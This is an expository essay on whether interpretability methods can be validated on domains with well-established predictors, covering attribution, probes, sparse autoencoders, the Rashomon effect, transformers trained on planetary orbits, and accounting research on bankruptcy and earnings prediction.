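# Validating interpretability methods on domains whose predictors are already known

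## The problem of checking an interpretability method

Interpretability research tries to find out what a trained machine learning model uses to reach its outputs. It is needed because people specify how a neural network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Training adjusts the network's weights, sometimes billions of them, until the outputs are good enough, but it leaves no written account of how the network produces them. An *interpretability method* is a procedure that supplies part of that account by reporting which inputs, internal features or components of the model produce its output.

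For most models, nobody knows in advance what an interpretability method should find, so its output is hard to check. One proposal is to test the methods in fields where decades of research have established what predicts the outcome. Accounting is a natural candidate, because researchers there have long studied which ratios forecast a firm's earnings or bankruptcy. A researcher would train a model on one of these forecasting tasks, apply the method to it, and check whether the method identifies the variables in the textbooks. Both a match and a mismatch would be harder to interpret as evidence about the method than they first appear.

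### What the methods report

A small neural network might take ten lines from a firm's annual accounts, such as sales, expenses, inventory, receivables, operating cash flow and debt, and output the probability that the firm's earnings will rise next year. If it outputs 0.9 for one firm, the main families of interpretability methods produce quite different kinds of statements about that number.

*Attribution* gives each of the ten lines a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. SHAP, the best-known attribution method, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff to split the gap between this firm's 0.9 and the average prediction among the lines. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the firm's data, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear model to the results. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) also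 covers partial dependence plots. A plot for inventory, for example, is made by setting inventory to one value for every firm in the data, leaving the other lines unchanged, averaging the predictions, and repeating this for the next value. All of these methods relate the model's inputs to its outputs without showing what happens inside the model.

As the ten numbers pass through the network, each layer produces a new list of numbers, its internal state. A *probe* is a small model, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains to predict a named quantity from that state. Profit margin is not one of the ten numbers, but if a probe can recover it from the second layer's state, then that layer holds information about margin. This does not show whether the network uses that information.

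A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) starts without a named quantity. It rewrites the internal state *h* as *Dz*, where *D* is a large dictionary of directions and *z* is a list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. Training minimises

‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

so that the first term punishes a poor reconstruction, the second punishes switching on many features at once, and λ sets the balance. A state of 64 numbers might become 512 possible features with a handful active for any one firm. The features arrive without labels. An analyst looks at the firms that activate feature 203 most strongly, notices that they are all retailers with swelling stockrooms, and writes down "inventory build-up". The hope is that each feature has one meaning, though Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may be illusory or play no causal part in the output.

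*Patching* and *ablation* change an internal state and measure the effect on the output. The usual replacements are the value from a different input, an average over many inputs, or zero (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*). If swapping in one unit's value from a struggling firm lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.4, that unit matters. If the output stays the same, either the unit doesn't matter or another unit compensates for it.

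*Circuit tracing* is meant to show the whole path from input to output. It produces a graph of components and the connections between them. For example, sales and expenses might feed a margin feature, margin and cash flow feed a second feature, and that second feature raises the output. In one version, called an attribution graph, each edge stands for a direct linear causal relationship between two features, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) explains. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts the internal methods by the question each can answer: whether a property is encoded (probing), whether a component causes a behaviour (patching), and what algorithm connects the input to the behaviour (circuit analysis).

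### Why nobody can simply look

Such a report is hard to check, even though anyone can inspect every weight in the model and rerun it on any input. The weights are not labelled with what they do, and good behaviour does not show which mechanism produced it. Two models may behave identically while relying on radically different mechanisms (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*). The true causes of a model's behaviour are therefore usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation directly (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026, *Would this change your answer?*).

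The obvious fallback is to test something that follows from the report. If cash flow matters most, blank out cash flow and the prediction should move. Researchers have turned this idea into many scores, and the scores disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common ones can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the three are simple enough to work through by hand. *Sufficiency* is the drop in the output when the model receives only the lines that the explanation names, and a small drop is good. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop when the model receives everything except those lines, and a large drop is good. Suppose that only three of the ten lines affect the output for our firm, like this:

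| Lines the model receives | Output |
|---|---|
| Cash flow, sales and expenses | 0.9 |
| Cash flow only | 0.7 |
| Expenses only | 0.5 |
| Sales and expenses | 0.8 |
| Cash flow and sales | 0.7 |

One explanation names cash flow and a rival names expenses. Cash flow scores better on sufficiency, with a drop of 0.2 when it is the only feature kept, against 0.4 for expenses. Expenses score better on comprehensiveness, because removing them causes a drop of 0.2 and removing cash flow causes a drop of only 0.1. The second drop is smaller because sales and expenses together give a profit margin, which can stand in for the missing cash flow. Since neither score contains an error, Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "accurately represents the model's behaviour" is an incomplete specification, and that the evaluator must decide which comparisons count.

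Some scores have simpler faults. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations by known amounts and tested whether six quality metrics detected the damage. Infidelity, the remaining score in the proof by Shanklin and colleagues, compares the change in output that an attribution predicts with the change that occurs. It failed to detect the damage when an explanation was shuffled. Metrics that reward simple, concentrated explanations gave the damaged version a better score than the intact one.

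Checks that intervene inside the model have the same problem. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally sized circuits from four language-model tasks. They scored each circuit the standard way, by replacing everything outside it and measuring how well the model's output was preserved. The circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method that produced the circuits. This happens partly because replacing everything else also changes the inputs to the parts that remain. Restoring selected original signals reversed 96 of 100 persistent wrong rankings.

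Karvonen and colleagues instead count an explanation as good if it helps someone predict what the model will do on an edited input. They gave an AI agent a transcript of a language model's behaviour and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it to judge whether the edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that read the model's internal states, including SAEs, did not improve the agent's judgments over the transcript alone. This is real evidence against the tools, but only as aids to predicting behaviour, since a tool could describe the internal computation correctly without helping on this test.

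Intervention is still the most direct evidence available, but the field has no agreed metric for certifying that an explanation is correct. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) raises the same problem, noting that explanations with similar scores can still be inconsistent or misleading. This makes it appealing to test methods on cases where the answer is already known.

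### Faithful and plausible explanations

In many fields, explanations can be checked against answers from human experts, but this risks confusing two properties that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning and *plausible* if it convinces people, and it can be one without the other. The field has largely adopted this distinction. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-sounding explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached it. The judge would be better off with no explanation. US lenders face a similar issue because the law requires them to give the principal reasons for refusing credit, and these must be the reasons that actually drove the decision.

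Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that a test of faithfulness should involve no human judgement and no human-provided answer key. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need one. An answer key records what the model *should* do, but a method must also explain the model's mistakes. Measuring whether explanations help users does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted content words, and would make better decisions even though the highlights would not reflect the model's reasoning.

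*A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) combines the two properties in one sub-score. It ranks models for medical records on 25 sub-scores, including Feature Importance Clarity, which covers both how well a model identifies the features behind a prediction and whether those features match what clinical experts would expect. In its iron deficiency example, a model that ranks haemoglobin and ferritin highest counts as more interpretable and more trustworthy than one that gives high importance to a feature with no clear clinical rationale.

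A high score of this kind would show that clinicians can recognise the explanation, which matters if the alternative is that they ignore the tool. It could not show that the explanation is faithful, because a method that printed "haemoglobin, ferritin" for every patient would do very well. A low score is ambiguous. The explanation may be wrong, or it may be an accurate report about a model that leans on something odd, such as which clinic ordered the test. A hospital would badly want to know the latter, and the score marks it down. (The framework does have a separate sub-score for how accurately explanations of single predictions represent the model's behaviour.)

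The published rankings do not go even that far, because Lotfian Delouee and colleagues, as they acknowledge, infer the scores from design documents. Each model starts with 10 on every sub-score and loses a point for each relevant property that its documentation lacks. A model with no explainability tools loses one point on each of the four interpretability sub-scores. Only one of the eight top-ranked models, SAINT, gets full marks for interpretability, because of its attention mechanism, which weighs parts of the input against each other. Jacovi and Goldberg chose attention as their example of a supposedly built-in explanation whose faithfulness later work put in doubt.

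*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes two other benchmarks, FIX and T-FIX, that score explanations by how well they fit experts' concepts in fields such as astrophysics and medicine. It classifies both under understandability, which is a more careful label for this sort of scoring and seems correct.

### A chip that engineers already understood

A better answer key would describe the system under analysis. Jonas and Kording (2017) had such a key in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, which studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers designed the chip and understand it at every level. An earlier team had reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate it starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording recorded from the simulation as if it were a brain and applied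 the standard tools of neuroscience.

They first removed transistors one at a time, the equivalent of a brain lesion. For 1,565 of them the removal changed nothing, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Some of the others stopped only one game. The transistors implement simple functions such as addition, and the games happen to use different ones, but someone reasoning as in a brain lesion study might have concluded that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong.

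Next they looked at what each transistor's activity tracked. A few closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but the five they plotted have no direct role in setting that brightness.

In the most instructive analysis, Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of the whole chip into six components and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One component matched the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The analysis recovered real and important variables in the system, but it still gave little insight into how the chip processes information.

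"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" concedes that a brain is not a processor, so a method's failure on a processor does not prove that it will fail on a brain. The paper recommends validating methods on complex systems that people already understand, and being wary of any method that cannot cope with them.

### The argument from established predictors

The accounting proposal belongs to this tradition, with one large difference. Jonas and Kording knew the workings of the system that they analysed. In the earnings case nobody knows the workings of the trained network. What researchers know is which variables forecast earnings, and that is a fact about the data, distinct both from what makes earnings rise and from what the model computes. To get from there to a verdict on a method takes an argument:

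1. Research has established which variables predict the outcome.
2. A model that predicts the outcome well uses those variables.
3. A sound method reports what the model uses.

Therefore a method that reports the established variables is sound, and one that does not is unsound.

If all three premises hold, the model uses the established variables (premise 2), and a sound method reports whatever the model uses (premise 3). A sound method's report therefore includes the established variables. This implies the second half of the conclusion, its contrapositive, that a method is unsound if its report omits any of them, but not the first half, its converse, that a method is sound if its report includes them.

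A procedure could pass this check without examining the model. Suppose it takes the training data, correlates each of the ten lines with next year's earnings, and prints the lines with the strongest correlations. If research has the predictors right, the procedure prints the established ones and passes. Given premise 2, its report is even true of this model. But it would print the same list for a network with random weights, or for one that ignores everything except debt, so it is not a sound method for finding out what models use. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that some attribution methods are also insensitive to the model's parameters. Passing may still be evidence for a method, but how strong that evidence is depends on how easily procedures like this one also pass.

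The second half of the conclusion follows from the premises, but its truth depends on premise 2. Premise 3 is close to a definition of soundness, and premise 1 lists variables without saying anything about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg's rule would exclude such a list from a test of faithfulness because it is a human answer key. Premise 2 is the proposal's only defence against this objection, because if the model does use the variables the textbooks list, agreeing with the textbooks is the same as agreeing with the model.

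Premise 2 could fail if features are correlated in the training data. Lee and colleagues describe toy data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor, so a neuron that responds to one responds equally to the other. Financial accounts contain weaker correlations of this kind. Suppose that inventory is a known predictor in the literature, and that inventory and receivables rise and fall together in the training firms. A network can then rely on receivables and ignore inventory with almost no loss of accuracy. A sound method would correctly report that the network uses receivables, and the test would reject the method.

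## Ground truth about the world, the data and the model

Inventory and receivables are one example of a general weakness in premise 2, the claim that a model which predicts the outcome well uses the variables that research has established. The premise seems stronger than it is because people use "ground truth" to mean three different things.

### Three things an answer key can describe

The *outcome process* is the process in the world that causes the outcome. Claims about it concern the effects of interventions, for example that a firm's earnings would rise if it cut its energy costs and nothing else changed.

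The *predictive structure* of the data describes which variables carry information about the outcome in a given population, whether or not they cause it. It is a property of the joint distribution P(X, Y) of the inputs X and the outcome Y. An input is informative if the distribution of Y differs between firms with different values of that input. It is informative beyond the other inputs if the distribution still differs when those firms match on all the others.

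The *model's computation* means the inputs and internal states that affect this trained model's output when changed. A model uses an input if changing only that input changes the output in at least one case. Rerunning the model is enough to settle this and requires no knowledge of firms.

A falling barometer predicts a storm without helping to cause one, so it belongs to the predictive structure but not to the outcome process. A cause can also fail to predict its effect. Burning fuel warms a house, but if a thermostat adjusts the fuel to hold the house at 20 degrees all winter, daily readings will show no link between fuel use and indoor temperature. Liang (2025) makes the same distinction between prediction and causation in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*. A model might predict which countries will escape poverty without identifying the causes of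 development, which a government would need to know to decide what to do.

A model may rely on variables that neither cause the outcome nor predict it in new cases. For example, a network trained on too few firms may use their registration numbers to predict earnings. It may also ignore a variable that both causes and predicts earnings, because another input predicts them equally well. A model can also use a cause of the outcome that has no predictive value in the data. If an analyst writes a forecasting formula that includes the interest rate, changing the rate changes the forecast. But in data from a single day, every firm faces the same rate, so the rate cannot help tell firms apart.

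A textbook list of financial ratios that predict earnings is ground truth about the data's predictive structure, but testing an interpretability method requires ground truth about the model's computation. The test does not depend on whether those ratios also cause earnings to rise.

### Two predictors with almost the same accuracy

A small calculation shows how loosely accuracy constrains what a model uses. Let x1 and x2 be standardised variables (mean 0, variance 1) with a correlation of 0.95, and let the outcome be y = x1 + e, where e is independent noise of variance 1. The variable x2 plays no part in producing y. The variance of y is 2, and R² is the share of that variance for which a model accounts. For the best linear rule built on a predictor p,

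R² = cov(y, p)² / (var(y) · var(p))

If p is x1, the covariance and the variance of p are both 1, so R² is 1/2. If p is x2, the covariance is 0.95 and R² is 0.9025/2, or 0.451. If p is the average of the two, the covariance and the variance are both 0.975, and R² is 0.4875.

| Model | Prediction | R² | Reliance on x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only x1 | x1 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| Reads only x2 | 0.95 · x2 | 0.451 | 1.0 |
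| Averages them | (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.4875 | 1.5 |

The last column is a measure from *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018). To calculate it, we swap the values of x1 between cases at random, so that they carry no information about y, and divide the model's resulting expected error by its normal error. A value of 1 means that the model does not rely on x1, and a value of 3 means that swapping the values triples the error (squared error, in this example).

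So the models have nearly the same accuracy, even though they differ completely in how they use x1. On a test set of 1,000 cases, the standard error of an R² near 0.5 is about 0.02, so a researcher who sees an R² of 0.48 cannot tell which of the three models produced it.

With unlimited data, ordinary least squares would use only x1, because x1 predicts y slightly better than x2 does. But real training often includes a penalty on large weights. Minimising the squared error plus 0.1 · (w1² + w2²) gives a weight of 0.64 to x1 and 0.31 to x2, and lowers R² by less than 0.01. Measurement error can even make x2 the better single predictor, though x2 still has no effect on y. This happens if the accounts record x1 with an independent error of variance 0.2, which leaves the recorded figure with an R² of only 0.417.

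Liang describes a measure called *completeness*, which is the share of the achievable improvement over a naive forecast that a model delivers:

Completeness = (error of naive forecast − error of model) / (error of naive forecast − lowest achievable error)

In the example, predicting the average for everyone gives an error of 2, and no model with these inputs can get below 1. The model that uses only x2 has an error of 1.0975, so it is 90% complete even though it doesn't use the variable that produces y.

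### The Rashomon effect

Breiman (2001) named this problem the *Rashomon effect* in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. His simplest example is a search for the best linear equation with five variables out of 30. There are about 140,000 possible subsets, and usually many of them have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman writes out three such equations. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, and its coefficient is −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in the other.

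Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Retraining a network on the same accounts could therefore change which inputs it uses without changing its accuracy.

Fisher and colleagues made the idea precise. Their *Rashomon set* contains every model in a chosen class whose expected error is at most ε above that of a reference model:

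R(ε) = { f : error(f) ≤ error(f_ref) + ε }

They then compute the lowest and highest reliance on a variable within the set, a range they call *model class reliance*. For the two predictors above, if the set contains all linear models at least as accurate as the one that uses only x2 (ε = 0.0975, with the x1 model as the reference), reliance on x1 ranges from 1 to about 8. The highest values come from models that give x1 about double its proper weight and subtract x2 to compensate.

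Premise 2 is defensible when stated as a range like this, which uses knowledge about the data to make a bounded claim about the model. Fisher and colleagues used such a range to study COMPAS, a proprietary score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, without access to the model's internals. They fitted a broad class of models to the COMPAS scores and estimated how much any accurate model in that class could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that the class contained at least one accurate model that relied on these variables as much as COMPAS did.

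Dropping a variable and retraining does not solve the problem. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) points out that an algorithm's performance will not change if variables correlated with the missing one remain. In the example, removing x1 lowers R² by 0.049. The effect also limits what an analyst can infer about the outcome process. Rudin (2025) notes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that when many models are equally good, the analyst cannot determine which of them generated the data.

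### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Correlated ratios and noisy outcomes might seem an unfair test of premise 2. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used planets, whose motion follows an exact law, to test whether a model that predicts the outcome almost perfectly has learned the law.

They used Newton's laws to simulate solar systems with up to ten planets, leaving out the tiny pulls between the planets. Each system became a sequence of 1,000 positions, recorded at intervals of either a week or six months. They sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins to turn the positions into tokens, the discrete symbols that language models process. The training set held 10 million sequences and 20 billion tokens. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next token.

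On held-out systems, the model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, and their squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast in which each planet stays where it is.

Predicting orbits this accurately does not require a law of gravity. On a circular orbit, the next position is the last one rotated around the sun by the same angle as in the previous step. This rule is exact and uses neither mass nor force. Kepler predicted the planets' elliptical orbits from geometry decades before Newton explained them.

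Vafa and colleagues built an *inductive bias probe* to find out which kind of rule the transformer had learned. It tests how a model generalises from a little new data, unlike the more familiar kind of probe, which is a small model that reads internal states. They defined the *state* as the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine their later motion under Newton's laws. They then made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the output was a randomly chosen linear function of the state. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset and compared the copies' predictions on other inputs.

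Each of these datasets depends only on the state, so a model that generalises by state should give similar predictions for orbits in similar states, whichever dataset it was fine-tuned on. The transformer instead often gave different predictions for very similar states and similar predictions for very different ones.

Then they fine-tuned the model on gravitational force itself. With the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, the model predicted the remaining forces poorly. In a larger experiment they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of two-body systems and applied *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. Newton's law for a planet of mass m1 and a sun of mass m2 at distance r is

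F ∝ m1 · m2 / r²

The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m1)), and three of the five omitted distance. With a simple nearest-neighbour predictor that received the true state, the search found the correct law in all five samples, so neither the data nor the search was at fault. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies on piecemeal rules of thumb, and they link the result to the Rashomon effect. They also report weak inductive biases toward the true state in models trained on the board game Othello.

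Suppose a researcher used this transformer to validate an interpretability method, with Newton's law as the correct answer. If Vafa and colleagues are right, a sound method would find no law of gravity and so fail the test.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) dispute this reading. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, they argue that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the experiment but fitted a linear probe to the trained network's internal states without changing the network. On 50 test sets outside the training distribution, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw inputs and 0.05 for full fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the planet's speed and its distance from the star were harder to read from the network. They attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in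 which the star always had the same mass.

This is a serious objection to using the fine-tuned model as evidence about the original one. The narrow data explain the failure on our solar system, which has only one sun, better than they explain the odd formulas, since Vafa and colleagues describe sampling a wide range of star masses for the formula experiment. A probe shows that the network encodes information about force, but neither team has shown that the network uses it to predict positions. Premise 2 therefore remains unproven even in this case, where the law is exact and the accuracy nearly perfect.

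### What changes when the training changes

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked why the transformer had failed to learn Newton's mechanics and whether small changes in training would fix this. They used a simpler dataset of single planets on elliptical orbits around a fixed sun, and made three changes.

Liu and colleagues first replaced the bins with continuous coordinates. With bins, the network has to learn the layout of space from examples, including that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. In the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released, a linear readout recovered the coordinates from the tokens' internal representations with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a set of fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues think this rules out computing distances and hence forces, but that conclusion is too strong if Internò and colleagues are right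 that force can be read from deeper layers.

With continuous coordinates, small errors accumulated when the network predicted a whole orbit by feeding its own predictions back in, and the planet eventually fell into the sun or flew off. So Liu and colleagues also added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct for such errors.

These two changes made the forecasts accurate, but the network still did not learn Newton's law. Learning the law depended on cutting the context, the number of past positions the network receives, from 100 to two. Two positions are enough in Newtonian mechanics because together they give the planet's location and approximate velocity. Liu and colleagues then used linear probes to look for the force and the geometric parameters of the ellipse.

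| Past positions available | R² for reading the force | R² for reading the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

They call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context network Keplerian. The difference between 0.9 and 0.999 is less stark than those names suggest, and because the evidence again comes from probes, it shows only what the networks encode. Still, the same orbits and the same law produced networks with different internal quantities depending on context length, a design choice unrelated to astronomy.

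The Keplerian network also made more accurate forecasts. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its use of an ellipse, which draws on the whole history and so is less affected by noise. This is a problem for premise 2 because the proposal for testing interpretability methods encourages people to pick the most accurate model, which here represents the law less precisely.

Later experiments also find that more accurate forecasts can follow the physics less closely. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained several variants of the orbit transformer and checked whether their forecasts conserve angular momentum, as real orbits do. Adding a component that computes the geometry between pairs of bodies cut the mean squared position error from 0.203 to 0.063 but raised the drift in angular momentum from 0.45 to 0.61. They also repeated the force test. After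 fine-tuning, the plain model's predicted force directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 with the true ones, where 1 would be perfect. A variant trained on relative positions, with an extra objective about change over time, reached 0.54, though that comparison used a single training run.

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) reports a similar result in agents that learn to control simulated machines. One agent, TD-MPC2, learns a model of its environment along with separate components that estimate rewards and choose actions. Using camera images, it performed well at swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, although its learned model predicted almost nothing about how they would move. When the researchers removed the other components and planned with the learned model alone, performance dropped sharply.

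### When premise 2 is safe

Accuracy can sometimes prove that a model uses a variable. A model that ignores x1 cannot beat the best possible function of the other inputs, so a model whose accuracy on fresh data exceeds that limit must be using x1. In the two-predictor example, the limit without x1 is 0.451. The averaging model scores 0.4875, so a test set large enough to distinguish the two values would prove that the model uses x1 to some degree.

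This argument is less useful when the predictors are more redundant. If their correlation is ρ, the ceiling without x1 is ρ²/2. When ρ is 0.95, the ceiling is less than 0.05 below the best achievable score. When ρ is 0.5, the ceiling drops to 0.125, and any decent model scores above it. In Fisher and colleagues' terms, premise 2 is safe for a variable when even the lowest reliance on it in the Rashomon set is above 1. When they wrote, computing the range of reliance across that set was an open problem for neural networks.

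Researchers have to estimate the ceiling. Liang explains that they can do this with a lookup table in laboratory data with many repeated observations of each combination of inputs, but not in most observational data, where they use a flexible learning algorithm instead. If the algorithm falls short of the true ceiling, researchers who rely on this argument will conclude that the model uses a variable it does not use.

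The argument also applies only to inputs. Force is not an input to the orbit transformer, which receives only positions and time intervals. A network can predict the same next position by computing a force, an ellipse or something with no name, and its accuracy would not show which it used. Established predictors are therefore a safer answer key for methods that score inputs than for methods meant to find internal concepts.

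Researchers who build their own data can remove the redundancy. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed geometric shapes on pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books and sampled the backgrounds for every class of shape from the same distribution. The background therefore does not predict the class, so networks with about 99% test accuracy must be using the shape. The design still does not determine which part of the shape they use, since a corner may be enough to identify a triangle. Domeniconi and colleagues consider ground truth ill-defined for real photographs, because a network may recognise a bird by the trees behind it.

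With natural data, the best remaining check is to test the model where the usual correlations break. The three models in the table had nearly equal scores when they were fitted, with x1 and x2 correlated at 0.95. If they are applied unchanged to a population where x1 and x2 are uncorrelated, the model that uses only x1 still has an R² of 0.50, but the averaging model falls to 0.25. The model that uses only x2 falls to −0.45, which is worse than forecasting the average for everyone. For the earnings model, this test would require firms whose inventory and receivables move separately. Held-out firms from the same population would not be enough, because they share the correlations of the training data.

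Premise 2 is least reliable when the predictors overlap, the outcome is noisy, and all the test data come from the same population as the training data. Noise matters because many models tend to fit data from noisy processes with nearly equal accuracy, as *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports. Earnings forecasts have the first two problems, since many accounting ratios are calculated from the same few lines of the accounts, and next year's earnings depend on much that this year's accounts do not record.

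## What accounting research knows about predicting earnings and failure

According to premise 1, research has established which variables predict the outcome. Accounting researchers have mostly studied whether a firm goes bankrupt, whether its earnings rise, and what its shares return to investors. A variable that predicts one of these outcomes may not predict the others, and the evidence is much stronger for some outcomes than for others.

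### Altman's bankruptcy score

Edward Altman published the Z-score, the best-known formula for predicting bankruptcy, in 1968. His *Predicting Financial Distress of Companies* (2000) describes how he developed the formula and how well it worked over the next three decades.

The original sample contained 33 American manufacturers that filed for bankruptcy between 1946 and 1965, and 33 surviving manufacturers matched by industry and approximate size. Altman began with 22 ratios and applied discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best separates two groups. Five of the ratios did the best job together:

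Z = 1.2·X1 + 1.4·X2 + 3.3·X3 + 0.6·X4 + 0.999·X5

The 1968 version expresses the first four ratios as percentages, so their weights are 100 times smaller. The table defines the ratios, shows how to calculate the score for an invented firm, and gives the averages in Altman's sample from the last accounts before bankruptcy.

| Ratio | Weight | Invented firm | Points | Average, bankrupt | Average, surviving |
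|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1: current assets minus current liabilities, over total assets | 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.06 | 0.41 |
| X2: retained earnings (profits kept in the firm over its whole life), over total assets | 1.4 | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.63 | 0.36 |
| X3: earnings before interest and taxes, over total assets | 3.3 | 0.08 | 0.26 | −0.32 | 0.15 |
| X4: market value of the shares, over total liabilities | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.48 |
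| X5: sales, over total assets | 0.999 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The firm scores 2.36. The bankrupt firms averaged −0.29 and the survivors 5.02, but the two groups' scores overlap in a range starting at 1.81, which Altman calls the zone of ignorance. A cut-off of 2.675 produced the fewest errors in the original tests and would classify our firm as a future bankrupt. Altman later recommended 1.81 as a more realistic cut-off, which would make the firm a predicted survivor.

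With accounts from the year before bankruptcy, the formula correctly classified 31 of the 33 bankrupt firms and 32 of the 33 survivors. It also identified 24 of 25 bankrupt firms in a new sample. In three later samples, which together cover 1969 to 1999, it identified between 82% and 94% of failing firms. Its accuracy falls quickly as it predicts further ahead. In the original sample, it identified 72% of bankrupt firms two years ahead, 48% three years ahead and 29% four years ahead.

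False alarms are a bigger problem. When Altman tested 66 manufacturers that had reported losses but survived, his formula classified 14 of them as bankrupt. By 1999, more than 20% of US industrial firms scored below the 1.81 cut-off. Suppose that 1% of firms fail in a year, and that the formula catches 84% of them at this cut-off, as it did among firms that defaulted between 1997 and 1999. Out of 10,000 firms, it would flag about 2,000, of which 84 would fail. Accuracy in the original study was high partly because half the firms in its sample went bankrupt.

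It is also hard to tell from this success which predictors are important. Sales over total assets (X5) did not differ significantly between the two groups on its own. Altman kept it because it worked well alongside the other ratios, and ranked it second in contribution to the formula. But if we multiply each ratio's difference in group averages by its weight, X5 contributes the least of the five, about 0.4 of a total difference of more than 5 points, and X3 contributes the most, about 1.6.

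Altman later removed X5, the ratio of sales to assets, because its typical value varies widely between industries. The resulting four-ratio formula uses the book value of the shares instead of their market value, and it gave exactly the same classification results as a five-ratio formula that also uses book value. A researcher who used the 1968 formula as the answer key could therefore mark an interpretability method wrong for omitting X5, even though a formula without X5 was equally accurate.

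Earlier bankruptcy studies had the same difficulty. Measures of profitability, liquidity (the ability to pay short-term bills) and solvency (the ability to cover all debts) dominated their results, but Altman notes that almost every study found a different ratio to be the best. Beaver's 1967 study favoured the ratio of cash flow to total debt. Altman did not include it among his 22 candidates because the necessary data were inconsistent.

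### Predicting whether earnings will rise

Early researchers thought changes in earnings were unpredictable apart from a steady drift. Later work found that line items in the accounts help predict them, as *Modeling Sustainable Earnings and P/E Ratios with Financial Statement Analysis* recounts.

The most influential of these studies is by Ou and Penman, from 1989. They started with 68 accounting variables, and Chen, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Future Earnings Changes Using Machine Learning and Detailed Financial Data*, describe how they narrowed them down. They first tested each variable separately in a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability, and kept the significant ones. They then put these into a single regression and removed insignificant variables step by step. The result is a probability, Pr, that next year's earnings per share will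 rise:

Pr = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + …))

A rise here is relative to the firm's trend, the average change over the previous four years. If earnings per share have been growing by 10 cents a year and grow by only 6 cents next year, that counts as a fall.

Ou and Penman (1989), in *Accounting Measurement, Price-Earnings Ratio and the Information Content of Security Prices*, explain that the other numbers help because they distinguish earnings that will recur from those due to temporary causes. For example, a firm that sells a factory at a profit has higher earnings that year, but it cannot sell the same factory again.

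This can give predictors a surprising sign. Goslin, Chai and Gunasekarage (2012), in *The Usefulness of Financial Statement Information in Predicting Stock Returns*, applied the procedure to New Zealand companies, starting with 54 ratios. Five remained in the final earnings model, including return on assets and pre-tax profit divided by sales, both with negative weights. Ou and Penman had found negative weights on similar ratios. These signs are correct because a very profitable year makes a fall in earnings more likely, but someone who judged an explanation by common sense might reject it because of them.

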